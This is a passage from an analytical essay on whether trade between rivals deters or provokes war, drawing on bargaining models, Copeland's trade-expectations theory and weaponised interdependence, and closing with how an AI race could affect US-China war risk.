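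Those who argue that trade restrains rivals point mainly to the crisis of 1911, when France sent troops to the Moroccan capital and Germany demanded compensation. Talks broke down in July and war seemed close. France and Britain then withdrew money from German banks. This set off a financial crisis in September, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. In 1956 the United States sold pounds and blocked Britain's access to International Monetary Fund money until Britain stopped its attack on Egypt.

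These cases are hard to interpret. Germany and Britain may have learned how determined the other side was, or they may have been unable to bear the financial damage. The United States lost little by selling pounds, so the sale was weaker evidence of its determination than a sacrifice would have been. Other evidence fits the theory better. Kim (2013) found that a state is less likely to answer a military challenge in kind when the challenger depends heavily on trade with it, as one would expect if risking that trade makes the challenger look serious.

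Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) puts more weight on finance than on trade. Investors can sell a country's bonds within hours, so a leader's threats can cost the country money at once. A government that has already cut most of its ties with a rival through decoupling has fewer steps left between a diplomatic protest and a military threat.

### Poor prizes and peaceful interests

Trade may also make conquest less rewarding. Richard Rosecrance argued in the 1980s and 1990s that states could do better by trading than by taking land, and that the most advanced would rely increasingly on design, finance and skills. Stephen Brooks added in *Producing Security* (2005) that multinational firms now spread production over many countries, so an invader would capture only part of each supply chain. Skilled workers can also leave, or work badly for a conqueror. In the bargaining theory, reducing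 the gains from conquest has the same effect as raising the costs of war.

An invader can still profit from an industrial economy. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) showed that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from occupied western Europe. Many governments also fight for things other than wealth. Taiwan's chip factories might be useless to an invader, because they depend on foreign machines and on engineers who might flee. That may not deter Beijing much, since it claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips.

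The last argument concerns domestic politics. The political scientist Patrick McDonald argues in *The Invisible Hand of Peace* that private property and competitive markets make leaders more responsive to the public and leave them less room to enrich themselves and their allies. Etel Solingen, whom Gartzke and colleagues cite, found a similar influence in coalitions of people who gain from an open economy. When such coalitions govern neighbouring countries, they can strengthen one another and build a peaceful region.

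Arms makers gain from war, and they lobby too. Paul Papayoanou raised a more serious problem, that business interests may restrain only one of the two rivals. If exporters can hold back the government that is satisfied with the status quo but not the one that wants to change it, the second can threaten to cut off trade and expect the first to give way. China's exporters have plenty to lose from a war, but it's far from clear that they could stop the Communist Party from starting one.

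### A model of the United States and China

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, develop the lost-trade argument in the most detail. They combine a model of world trade with a model of diplomacy between two countries in a dispute. The trade model gives each country's opportunity cost of war, which both governments know. But each leader also has private reasons to be more willing to fight than that cost alone would make them, such as a hope of victory or prestige, and the other leader can't see these reasons.

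Each leader announces how much war would cost them, and the one who announces the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference, so both are tempted to announce a low figure. If the two figures add up to zero or less, the talks fail and war begins, even though peace would have been better for the two countries combined. When both leaders bargain as well as they can, war begins whenever their true costs add up to less than a quarter of the publicly known total.

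Call the two publicly known costs C₁ and C₂, and let η (the Greek letter eta) measure how much private information there is. With one particular assumption about how the private reasons vary, the chance of settling the dispute peacefully is

((C₁ + C₂) / η)², up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose that war would cost each country 14.4 percent of its consumption, for a total of 28.8, and that η is also 28.8. Peace is then certain. If the total falls by 9 percent, to 26.2, the chance of peace falls by 17 points, to 83 percent, because the formula squares the ratio of the total to η. The formula applies only while the total is more than three quarters of η, or 21.6 here, so the chance of peace in this model never falls below about 56 percent. The model does not cover disputes in which the two sides together might gain from war.

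The sum of the two costs determines whether peace holds, and the difference between them determines which side makes concessions to keep it. If war would cost China 0.4 percentage points more than it would cost the United States, China makes concessions worth 0.2 percent of consumption on average. In an extension of the model that includes armies, the stronger side receives larger concessions, but the chance of war doesn't change. Similarly, in Fearon's theory, a shift in strength moves the bargaining range without narrowing it.

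By the same formula, a leader who likes war could easily cancel the effect of trade. In another extension, Mayer and colleagues give one country an autocrat who gets a personal benefit from fighting, and subtract that benefit from the total. A benefit worth 2.6 percent of consumption would lower the total from 28.8 to 26.2 and the chance of peace to 83 percent. Rivals' trade with each other restrains them, but their trade with third countries can make peace less likely, because a country with many other suppliers can replace some of what it would lose in a war.

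### What the figures show

Mayer and colleagues apply the model to trade data for 1995 to 2020. They assume a conventional war between the two countries that cuts output by 13 percent, raises the cost of trade between them by more than half, and raises the cost of their trade with everyone else by about 3 percent. They leave out deaths and nuclear weapons.

The cost of such a war to the United States rose as Americans bought more from China, and peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of consumption. Only about 1.3 percentage points of this came from trade, and the rest was mostly war damage. Even the 1.3 points depend on counting Chinese parts inside other goods. Including those parts made American exposure to China in 2020 more than three times as large as consumers' direct purchases would suggest.

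China's cost was at first higher than America's, largely because China relied on selling to Americans. In the model, China was making concessions worth 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace in the mid-1990s, and none by 2015. Nobody observed these concessions directly, and they could have taken any form from a softer line at the United Nations to restraint near Taiwan. The data do show that the two countries' dependence on each other became more even, which in this theory made their bargaining power more even too.

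The chance of war is much less certain, because Mayer and colleagues didn't estimate η. They argue that past wars are a poor guide to how well Washington and Beijing understand each other today. They set η so that peace is only just certain in the model in 2018, which means any loss of trade would create a risk of war. The table shows how much the results depend on this choice. The second column uses a total cost of 28.8, and the third subtracts 1.3 points for each country, roughly the part due to trade.

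| Private information (η) | Chance of peace with trade | Chance of peace without trade |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 28.8 | 100% | 83% |
| 32 | 81% | 67% |

The direction of trade's effect on the risk of war is more reliable than its size, which depends on how well the two governments understand each other. If they understand each other slightly better than in the baseline, ending all trade adds no risk of war. If they understand each other worse, war is already a real possibility, and losing trade makes it considerably more likely.

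### Decoupling in the model

Mayer and colleagues then simulate the United States raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. When the cost of selling to the United States rises by 25 percent, Chinese sales there fall from $556 billion to $192 billion. War becomes less costly for Americans because they rely less on China. It also becomes less costly for the Chinese, even though China doesn't retaliate. Lower American demand reduces Chinese wages, which makes Chinese goods cheaper everywhere, including in China, where they replace American imports. With both countries less dependent on each other, the chance of peace drops by about 3 percentage points. *The Safety Paradox* (Phillips and Méjean 2026), an interview, discusses a similar estimate, that a tariff increase of 20 points, roughly what the first Trump administration imposed, raises the probability of war by about 2 percent.

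A large country can gain from a moderate tariff in peacetime, because its foreign suppliers cut their prices to keep selling to it. In this model, the best American tariff on China is 13 percent if the risk of war is ignored and 8 percent if it is taken into account. An official who assumed that the risk of war was fixed would instead conclude that it justified a higher tariff, because tariffs would seem to strengthen America's position without making it less safe.

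The lesson reverses when war is already likely. A country that expects to fight gains more from reducing its wartime losses in advance than it loses by making war a little more probable. In the simulations, security considerations begin to favour some decoupling once the chance of a peaceful settlement falls to about 70 percent. The best tariff returns to 13 percent only when that chance drops below 60 percent, close to the lowest value the model allows. These are chances of settling a dispute that has already arisen, not chances of peace in any given year.

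The model probably makes decoupling look safer than it is, because the wars that break out in it are those that leaders privately mind least. Once their private gains are counted, the average war costs the United States about 3.5 percent of consumption instead of 14 percent. A 3-point rise in the risk of war then costs about a tenth of one percent. But if those gains go to leaders, as prestige or a place in history, ordinary people still bear the full 14 percent, and the same rise in risk costs them about four tenths of one percent. Counting deaths or any chance of nuclear escalation would raise that figure much further.

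### When power is shifting

All these results assume that war starts because leaders can't see each other's private reasons. Phillips and Méjean cite the American oil embargo of 1941 as a case where cutting trade brought war closer. But Japan's leaders attacked partly because they expected to fall behind. That is a commitment problem, and trade has to do much more to solve it than to solve a problem of hidden reasons.

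In the last section's example of preventive war, fighting now is worth 1.4 to the declining state, minus the cost of war. In peace it can get at most this year's prize, worth 1, plus whatever its rival concedes next year. The table shows what happens as trade, or anything else, raises the cost of war when the declining state's chance of winning next year is only 0.2.

| Cost of war to each side | War now | Best peaceful deal | Choice |
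|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

Doubling the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 of a year's prize does nothing to prevent war. The higher cost makes fighting less attractive now, but also next year, so the rising state can get away with conceding less. Peace holds only when the cost reaches 0.4. In Mayer and colleagues' figures, trade raised the cost of war by about a tenth, which would avert a preventive war only if the other costs were already close to the threshold. Because the cost matters relative to the prize, trade is more likely to be decisive in a dispute over fishing rights than in one over Taiwan.

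The result is less bleak if, as Powell assumes, the declining state can still drive a hard bargain next year. A higher cost of war then makes an attack less attractive now and increases what the declining state can claim next year. A cost of 0.2 would be enough to keep the peace even if the declining state expected to have no chance of winning a war next year.

Trade might give a declining state some of this bargaining power if its rival needed its market and the state could credibly threaten to close it. Mayer and colleagues cite work by Becko and O'Connor that treats trade as a commitment device of roughly this kind. But the American market gives the United States limited leverage over China, since it accounted for only about 1.5 percent of Chinese firms' total sales in 2018.

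Experiments suggest that the effect of the cost of war depends on the terms on offer. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a two-stage bargaining game in which the chance of winning a fight shifted towards the rising side between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when the two sides could talk or met repeatedly. High costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars in some cases, depending on what the rising side had offered in the first stage.

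## The case that trade can arm rivals and divide them

Critics of the argument that the prospect of losing trade deters war focus on what trade does long before any war. It makes rivals richer, so they can afford more weapons. It also makes them depend on each other, so one side can apply pressure and the other has reason to fear it.

### How trade changes spending on arms

Rivals arm in peacetime whether or not they ever fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe three ways trade changes how much rivals spend on arms. In each, two countries dispute something valuable and divide it according to their arms.

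Trade can affect how much rivals arm by changing the value of the resource they dispute, which economists call the factor-price channel. Consider two small countries that dispute land and trade at world prices neither can influence. If they export goods that take a lot of land to produce, trade makes land more valuable relative to labour. Each country then gains more by seizing an acre and gives up less by moving workers into the army, so both arm more. If they import such goods, trade makes land cheaper relative to labour and both arm less.

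In an invented example, two identical countries each have 60 units of food and dispute an oilfield that yields 80 units of oil. They make arms from food and divide the oil in proportion to their arms. People value food and oil equally, so the table measures living standards by the square root of the product of food and oil. Without trade, a unit of oil is worth one unit of food, and each country uses 20 units of food to make arms.

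| Situation | Each spends on arms | Living standard | Living standard if arms had stayed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Trade, with oil costing half a unit of food | 10 | 49.5 | 42.4 |
| Trade, with oil costing two units of food | 40 | 35.4 | 42.4 |

At either world price, trade would raise living standards to 42.4 if the two countries kept their arms unchanged. When oil is cheap, they import it, spend half as much on arms and gain far more than they would with unchanged arms. When oil is expensive, they export it, spend twice as much on arms and end up poorer than without trade.

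The terms-of-trade channel depends on who buys from whom. Suppose the two rivals are large and buy different goods from each other. If Home arms more and takes more of the disputed land, Rival can make less of the good that Home imports, so Home pays a higher price for it. Trade therefore gives both rivals a reason to arm less. The effect reverses if the two rivals don't trade with each other but sell the same good to other countries. Each then gets a better price when the other produces less, so the chance to trade with a friendly country gives both another reason to arm.

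Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov found some evidence in 2020 that countries spend more on their armed forces when trading with their rivals is costly, and less when trading with their friends is costly.

The income channel is closest to the realists' worry about relative gains. Trade raises both countries' incomes today, and each uses part of the gain to arm for a dispute that may come later. A small country usually gains more from trade in proportion to its size, and in this model it also puts a larger share of its gain into arms. It remains weaker than its partner, but the gap narrows.

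For example, suppose a country with an income of 100 and one with an income of 1,000 each spend a tenth of it on arms. Trade then gives each another 20. If the small country spends half of this on arms and the large one a tenth, the small country's share of their combined arms rises from 9 to 16 percent. If they later divide everything they haven't spent on arms in proportion to their arms, the large country gets about 850, compared with 900 without trade. But if only a tenth of that is in dispute, the large country gets about 911, so trade leaves it better off.

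China's rise looks a little like this. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its economy was about an eighth the size of America's at market exchange rates. Trade was only one cause of the growth that followed, but without that growth China could not have built its present navy. This may help explain why Americans disagree about whether the trade was a mistake. Those who think the two countries have little to fight over will count the cheaper goods as a gain, while those who expect a war over Taiwan will worry more about the navy.

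Defenders of trade can answer that rivals may arm without fighting. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, study two countries that arm and then choose between war and a settlement. War can look attractive because the winner can stop arming, as in Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence. The temptation is strongest for rivals of similar size, since they arm most heavily against each other.

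Trade works against the temptation. If the two countries make sufficiently different goods, the gains from trade can be enough to keep the peace, sometimes without any arms. If war is destructive enough, peace holds whether they trade or not. But if war does only moderate damage and the two countries make similar goods, peace lasts only if one is much larger than the other. The United States and China are now close in size, and China increasingly makes the things that Americans make. In this model, then, peace between them would depend more on how destructive a war would be than on trade.

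### Dependence as leverage

A government can also use trade itself to hurt another country. The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its smaller neighbours. Suppose trade worth $5 billion makes up half of a small country's total trade and 1 percent of a large country's. Both countries gain from this trade, but ending it would be a crisis for the small country and only a nuisance for the large one, so the large one can demand concessions by threatening to end it.

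In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Eichengreen describes two effects that Hirschman identified. The "influence effect" is the power to hurt a partner by interrupting trade. The "supply effect" is the strength a country gets from trade by building up stocks and buying from reliable partners. A country that fears another's influence can respond by improving its own supplies.

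A country's leverage grows much faster than its market share. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a country that controls 95 percent of an essential input has far more power than one that controls 85 percent. Other suppliers would have to produce twenty times as much to replace the first country's sales, but only about seven times as much to replace the second's. An alternative supplier with a tenth of the market can therefore remove much of a dominant country's power.

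Networks can create the same kind of power. Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponised interdependence* that firms tend to gather around whichever hub already has the most users, because a hub such as a payment system is more useful when everyone else is on it. Firms build these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was building. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and almost every large bank depended on it.

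Control of a hub lets a government watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In 1992 an international body set up to fight money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company that only carries messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorists' money.

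In Fearon's theory, better information about a rival should make war less likely. But this kind of surveillance informs only one side, and that side may be unable to use what it learns in bargaining, as Japan was in 1904.

A government can also shut others out of a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The European Union banned such service in March, and SWIFT disconnected as many as 30 banks. Iran then made lifting the ban one of its main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

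A government with a hub on its territory cannot always use it this way. The European Union has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act against Iran only when its members agreed. American agencies collected huge amounts of data from internet companies, but the United States seldom cut other countries off from the internet, because it had few legal means of doing so and thought an open internet served its interests. Oil gives little control of this kind, because there are many sellers and no hub they all use.

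Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, leading theorists of interdependence, had expected these imbalances to shrink as other hubs grew. Farrell and Newman thought networks usually become more lopsided, but expected countries to look for ways to avoid the hubs once governments began using them as weapons. Both sides have been partly right. The United States and its allies could still freeze Russia's dollar reserves in 2022, but Clayton and colleagues think Russia had reduced the damage by building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after 2014. Eichengreen says about 1,700 banks now use China's system, directly or indirectly.

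In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticized his early work for making dependence look too permanent. A small country may think about its dependence every day while the large one hardly notices, so the small country may work harder to escape it than the large one does to preserve it.

China is in a much stronger position than Germany's neighbours were in the 1930s. In 2025 it answered American tariffs and export controls by limiting its own exports of critical minerals, and the two governments agreed to a truce late that year. Eichengreen compares the situation to nuclear deterrence and finds it alarming, because a miscalculation could do enormous damage. Natalucci and Rebucci make the same comparison but are more hopeful.

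Liberals can also reply that coercion may work against the coercer's own interests. Each country that leaves a payment system makes it less useful to those that stay, which encourages others to leave too. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can do better by binding itself to rules that limit coercion, because others will then remain in its network. This is close to the traditional liberal case for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. But a government that sees an emergency, such as a rival's weapons programme, may think coercion is worthwhile even if it drives countries out of the network.

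### The fear of being cut off

Leverage can lead to war if the dependent country would rather fight than live under the threat. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a country that relies heavily on trade with others has a strong reason to keep the peace if its leaders expect the trade to continue, and a strong reason to consider war if they expect to be cut off.

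In an invented example, a country gains 10 a year from importing oil and has built its industry around those imports. If its suppliers cut it off, it loses 30, because factories stand idle and new sources take years to develop. Its leaders think a war to seize oilfields would leave the country 12 worse off, after counting the oil it captured.

| Chance that the oil keeps coming | Expected value of peace | Value of war | Choice |
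|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | −12 | Peace |
| 50% | −10 | −12 | Peace |
| 40% | −14 | −12 | War |

A country that had never imported oil would gain nothing from the oil trade in peace and lose 12 in a war, so it would never fight. Dependence makes peace more attractive while leaders trust their suppliers, but it can make war more attractive once they lose that trust. The suppliers could in principle offer a deal that both sides prefer to war, but they would have to promise not to cut off the oil later, and the difficulty of making that promise credible is a commitment problem.

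Copeland starts from the realist assumption that states mainly seek security rather than wealth or honour, as Hu (2021) explains in a Chinese review of his book. He studied great-power conflicts from the Napoleonic Wars to the end of the Cold War. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* quotes his finding that economic interdependence played "a moderate to strong causal role" in thirty of forty case periods.

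The thirty cases include some in which interdependence was one cause among several, so the count does not mean that trade caused thirty wars. Another reader of the same archives might also have judged some cases differently. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, agreed with Copeland that economic issues are central to world politics but had concerns about the theory and the research design. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) add Britain's 1856 attack on China, at the start of the Second Opium War, to the examples of wars over a worsening trade relationship, but accept that such wars may be rare.

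Japan in 1941 is the strongest case. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had been fighting in China since 1937. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and stopped selling it oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oilfields of the East Indies, did the same. Japan's navy had enough oil for two years at most. Its leaders could leave China, run out of fuel, or take the East Indies by force. In December they attacked the East Indies' neighbours and the American fleet that might have stopped them.

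Historians have argued over whether American officials meant the embargo to be total. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate, and that American policy towards Britain and the Netherlands in the preceding decades had helped make Japan dependent on American oil. If so, the United States had the kind of leverage Hirschman described, and using it led to war.

A liberal can reply that Japan lost its oil because it was conquering its neighbours, and that its dependence would have been harmless if its leaders had been content to trade. Copeland answers that Japan tried hard to avoid war with the United States until the embargo. Both could be true, because Japan had been expanding partly to free itself from foreign suppliers, and its expansion made those suppliers more hostile. Its attempts to become safer therefore made further embargoes more likely, much as in Jervis's security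 dilemma.

Gartzke's more basic objection is that Copeland's theory is the old argument about opportunity cost under another name. Leaders have always weighed the trade they expect to have, so trade they expect to lose anyway can't restrain them. This is correct and explains why deterrence fails after an embargo, but it doesn't explain why a dependent country might be readier to fight than one that never traded. In the example, the dependent country is readier because being cut off damages it and because it has a chance to seize replacement supplies.

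Growth can make such fears worse. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a model by Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke in which a rising power needs an imported material for both its weapons and its consumer goods, and an established power could blockade it. If the rising power expects to need far more imports as it grows, it may expect to be weaker in a future war despite being richer, and so it may attack first. In this model the rising power has the motive for preventive war, which is usually attributed to the declining power.

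Copeland applies the theory to the United States in *A World Safe for Commerce*, which covers American foreign policy from the Revolution to the rise of China. He thinks China's military buildup and foreign investments could be signs of aggression, or just what any rising power would do to secure its supplies. He advises the United States to keep strong forces in East Asia while assuring China that it can keep trading as long as it avoids aggression. He argues that all-out economic containment could push China towards war over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

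The advice works only if Chinese leaders believe both the threat and the promise. They have reason to doubt the promise, because one American president can undo another's assurances, and restrictions on technology have grown under presidents of both parties. The threat also weakens each time the United States carries out part of it, because China then has less trade left to lose.

### Trading with the enemy

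*Trade in War* (Grinberg 2025) shows that trade often continues between countries at war, though both sides have so far assumed that war ends it. Britain continued some trade with its enemies until six weeks before the end of the First World War. India sold steel and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war. Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine for almost three years after the invasion of February 2022.

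Grinberg argues that governments decide product by product whether to keep trading with an enemy. They compare how long the enemy would take to turn a product into military strength with how long the war will probably last. They also compare how much the country would lose by giving up the trade with what is at stake in the war. A government that expects a short war can keep selling cotton, because the fighting will be over before the cotton helps the enemy's army. If the war lasts longer than expected, the government bans more products. Britain did this after the first six months of the First World War, and it started the Second World War with far tighter rules because it expected a long fight for survival.

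Neutral countries give governments another reason to keep trading. Since the Crimean War, neutral countries have usually been free to trade with both sides of a war, so a government that bans a sale may lose the business to a neutral competitor. "Neutral states could take over your long-term market share," Grinberg told MIT News.

Leaders who expect a short, limited war can also expect to keep much of their trade, which weakens the claim that a country puts all its trade at risk by going to war. The prospect of losing trade therefore does little to stop them. Trade should be best at deterring long wars for survival, but nuclear weapons already make those unlikely between the United States and China. Grinberg's argument, in a Foreign Affairs essay that Dnes.bg published in Bulgarian, implies that a short war between them would probably not end all their trade. Both might still allow sales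 of goods that take a long time to affect the fighting, such as American wood pulp, or that a major industry can't do without, such as Chinese graphite for American car batteries.

The strongest reply is that trade may not happen even when governments permit it. Grinberg studies what governments allow, and accepts that fighting can close routes, make ships hard to insure and frighten merchants away. Recorded trade between enemies usually falls to very little, although some of it moves through neutral countries. Her theory also leaves out finance, and investors could sell Chinese or American assets on the first day of a war whatever the customs rules said. A war that leaders expect to be short may also turn out to be long. British firms that were free to sell to Germany in August 1914 lost most of that business within a year.

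Grinberg's finding matters less for estimates that don't depend on trade stopping completely. Mayer and colleagues, for example, assumed that trade would continue at a higher cost, and attributed only a small part of the American loss to trade. That part would be even smaller if governments protected the most valuable trade.

### Which trade matters

*Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on Copeland's first book, finds considerable evidence for both the liberal claim that trade gives countries more to lose from war and the realist claim that it makes them vulnerable. The two claims are compatible because they are often about different goods. Furniture and antibiotic ingredients can have the same value in trade statistics, but an American shop that can't get Chinese furniture will find another supplier, while a hospital that runs out of an antibiotic can't wait for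 someone to build a factory. Even trade that a country badly needs will restrain its leaders only if they expect it to continue.

Governments may therefore do better with narrower measures than general decoupling. Clayton and colleagues recommend that countries find new suppliers only for the few things they badly need and can't easily get elsewhere. A country that does this has less to lose from a war and may be quicker to fight, but the rest of its trade stays in place. The policy also frightens a rival less than an embargo does. Stockpiling antibiotics may look like preparation for war, but it doesn't touch the rival's own supplies. An embargo on something the rival can't make for itself may slow the rival's army, but it also gives the rival's leaders reason to expect that they will lose other imports later.

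## How advanced AI could make war more likely, or less

An embargo of this kind already covers the advanced chips that firms use to build and run AI. The United States restricts their sale to China, although it has loosened the rules several times. Supporters of the restrictions often expect AI to determine which country is stronger. The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy predicts that AI "will decide the future", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI.

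Most of these hopes and fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which would be far more able than any person. Scholars and officials disagree about whether either would make war between the two countries more likely.

### A country of geniuses

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would exist within a year or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the phrase as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that could work without pause on anything from essays to weapons. Amodei wrote in the same essay that this might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

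Later in the year, Amodei restated the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could put 10 million of them to work on each of military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, intelligence gathering and general science. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing American Marines from the Second World War.

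In the first section's model, Home loses when Rival becomes better at making arms, or when a lead in arms does more to decide a war. Four of the five uses Amodei lists are military, and the comparison with swordsmen implies that a modest lead would win almost everything. In the model's terms, he expects both changes at once.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, because the chip restrictions hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. They still think very fast progress is possible and would profoundly affect international relations.

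### How a lead could grow

A three-year lead would matter more if the country behind couldn't expect to catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* why it might fall further behind. Suppose an AI system does world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a person, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

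The table gives an invented example in which one country's AI ability starts at 1 and another's at 0.8, and shows the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's. In the second column, both countries' ability doubles every year. In the third, better AI speeds up research, so ability grows by 100 percent a year when it is at 1, 200 percent when it is at 2, and so on. The fourth column is the same as the third, except that each year the follower also closes half of the remaining gap by copying the leader.

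| Year | Steady doubling | AI speeds up research | AI speeds up research, and the follower copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.65 | 1.11 |

A lead therefore grows only if AI speeds up its own development and the leader can keep its methods secret. There is reason to doubt that it can. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on the race between the United States and China. In one, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that leading AI companies are far from able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work. He expects other countries to stay close behind, limited mainly by how many chips they have. This limit is also why Amodei wants democracies to deny chips to their adversaries.

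Chips might also change which country is rising. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) revisits the theory of Organski and Kugler, in which a country's power comes from its population, economy and political capacity. AI could affect all three. Hendrycks and colleagues think a large number of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, so a country's power would depend more on its chips and less on its people.

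China's shrinking workforce is one of the reasons Beckley and Brands gave for thinking the country has peaked, and AI workers could make up for it. A government that no longer expects to decline has less reason to act soon against Taiwan. But if China can't get enough chips, AI could leave it further behind and give its leaders more reason to hurry. So far, the link between AI and power-transition theory is only conceptual, and nobody has tested it.

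### The fear of acting too late

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may attack before that happens. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The country behind can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. It loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually, but attacking may seem less bad than waiting if AI improves abruptly.

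In an invented example, a country that is behind in AI values its current position at 40. It expects to keep 35 if its rival improves gradually, but only 10 if the rival makes an abrupt leap. Destroying the rival's datacentres would leave it with 25, after counting the rival's likely response. It expects to do better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a leap is more than 40 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that people seriously considered such attacks at the start of the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Brundage doubts that AI would allow as much time to reconsider. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and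 to build contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI might change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Leaders might also fear a rival's small lead in AI more than they should. AI Frontiers compares today's AI race with the naval race before the First World War. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, yet the German fleet fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. But policymakers seem to see falling behind in AI as losing everything. American commentators called the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that did better than they expected, a "Sputnik moment".

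Rendall and colleagues offer two reasons for calm. First, China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be racing towards superintelligence, and American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. Second, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely. But talk of a race might persuade China to start racing, and leaders could stop dismissing superintelligence if AI visibly began to speed up its own development.

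### AI and nuclear retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give a country. The first would let it dominate others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure. The second, which they call a strategic monopoly, would let it escape nuclear retaliation altogether. It might find all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike.

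Submarines matter most because they are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Researchers are using AI to separate such faint signals from noise and to search for materials that would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first goes to sea.

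James Fearon, who gives the main reply in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks even a country with a huge lead in AI couldn't count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or on stopping every missile launched in retaliation. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker can't test the whole plan in real conditions. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine other societies from within.

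A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. If an attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of China's 600 or so warheads, independent of the others, there would still be a 45 percent chance that at least one survived. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a single breakthrough might expose every submarine, or a single trick might save dozens of launchers. AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a RAND report, recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception.

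Fearon's argument explains well what a rational attacker would risk, but it doesn't show that the defender will feel safe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that wrongly fears a disarming strike might put its missiles on higher alert, or fire them sooner in a crisis.

### Faster decisions and false confidence

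Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes. In such a war, each side's automated systems would respond to the other's at machine speed and do serious damage before any leader understood what was happening.

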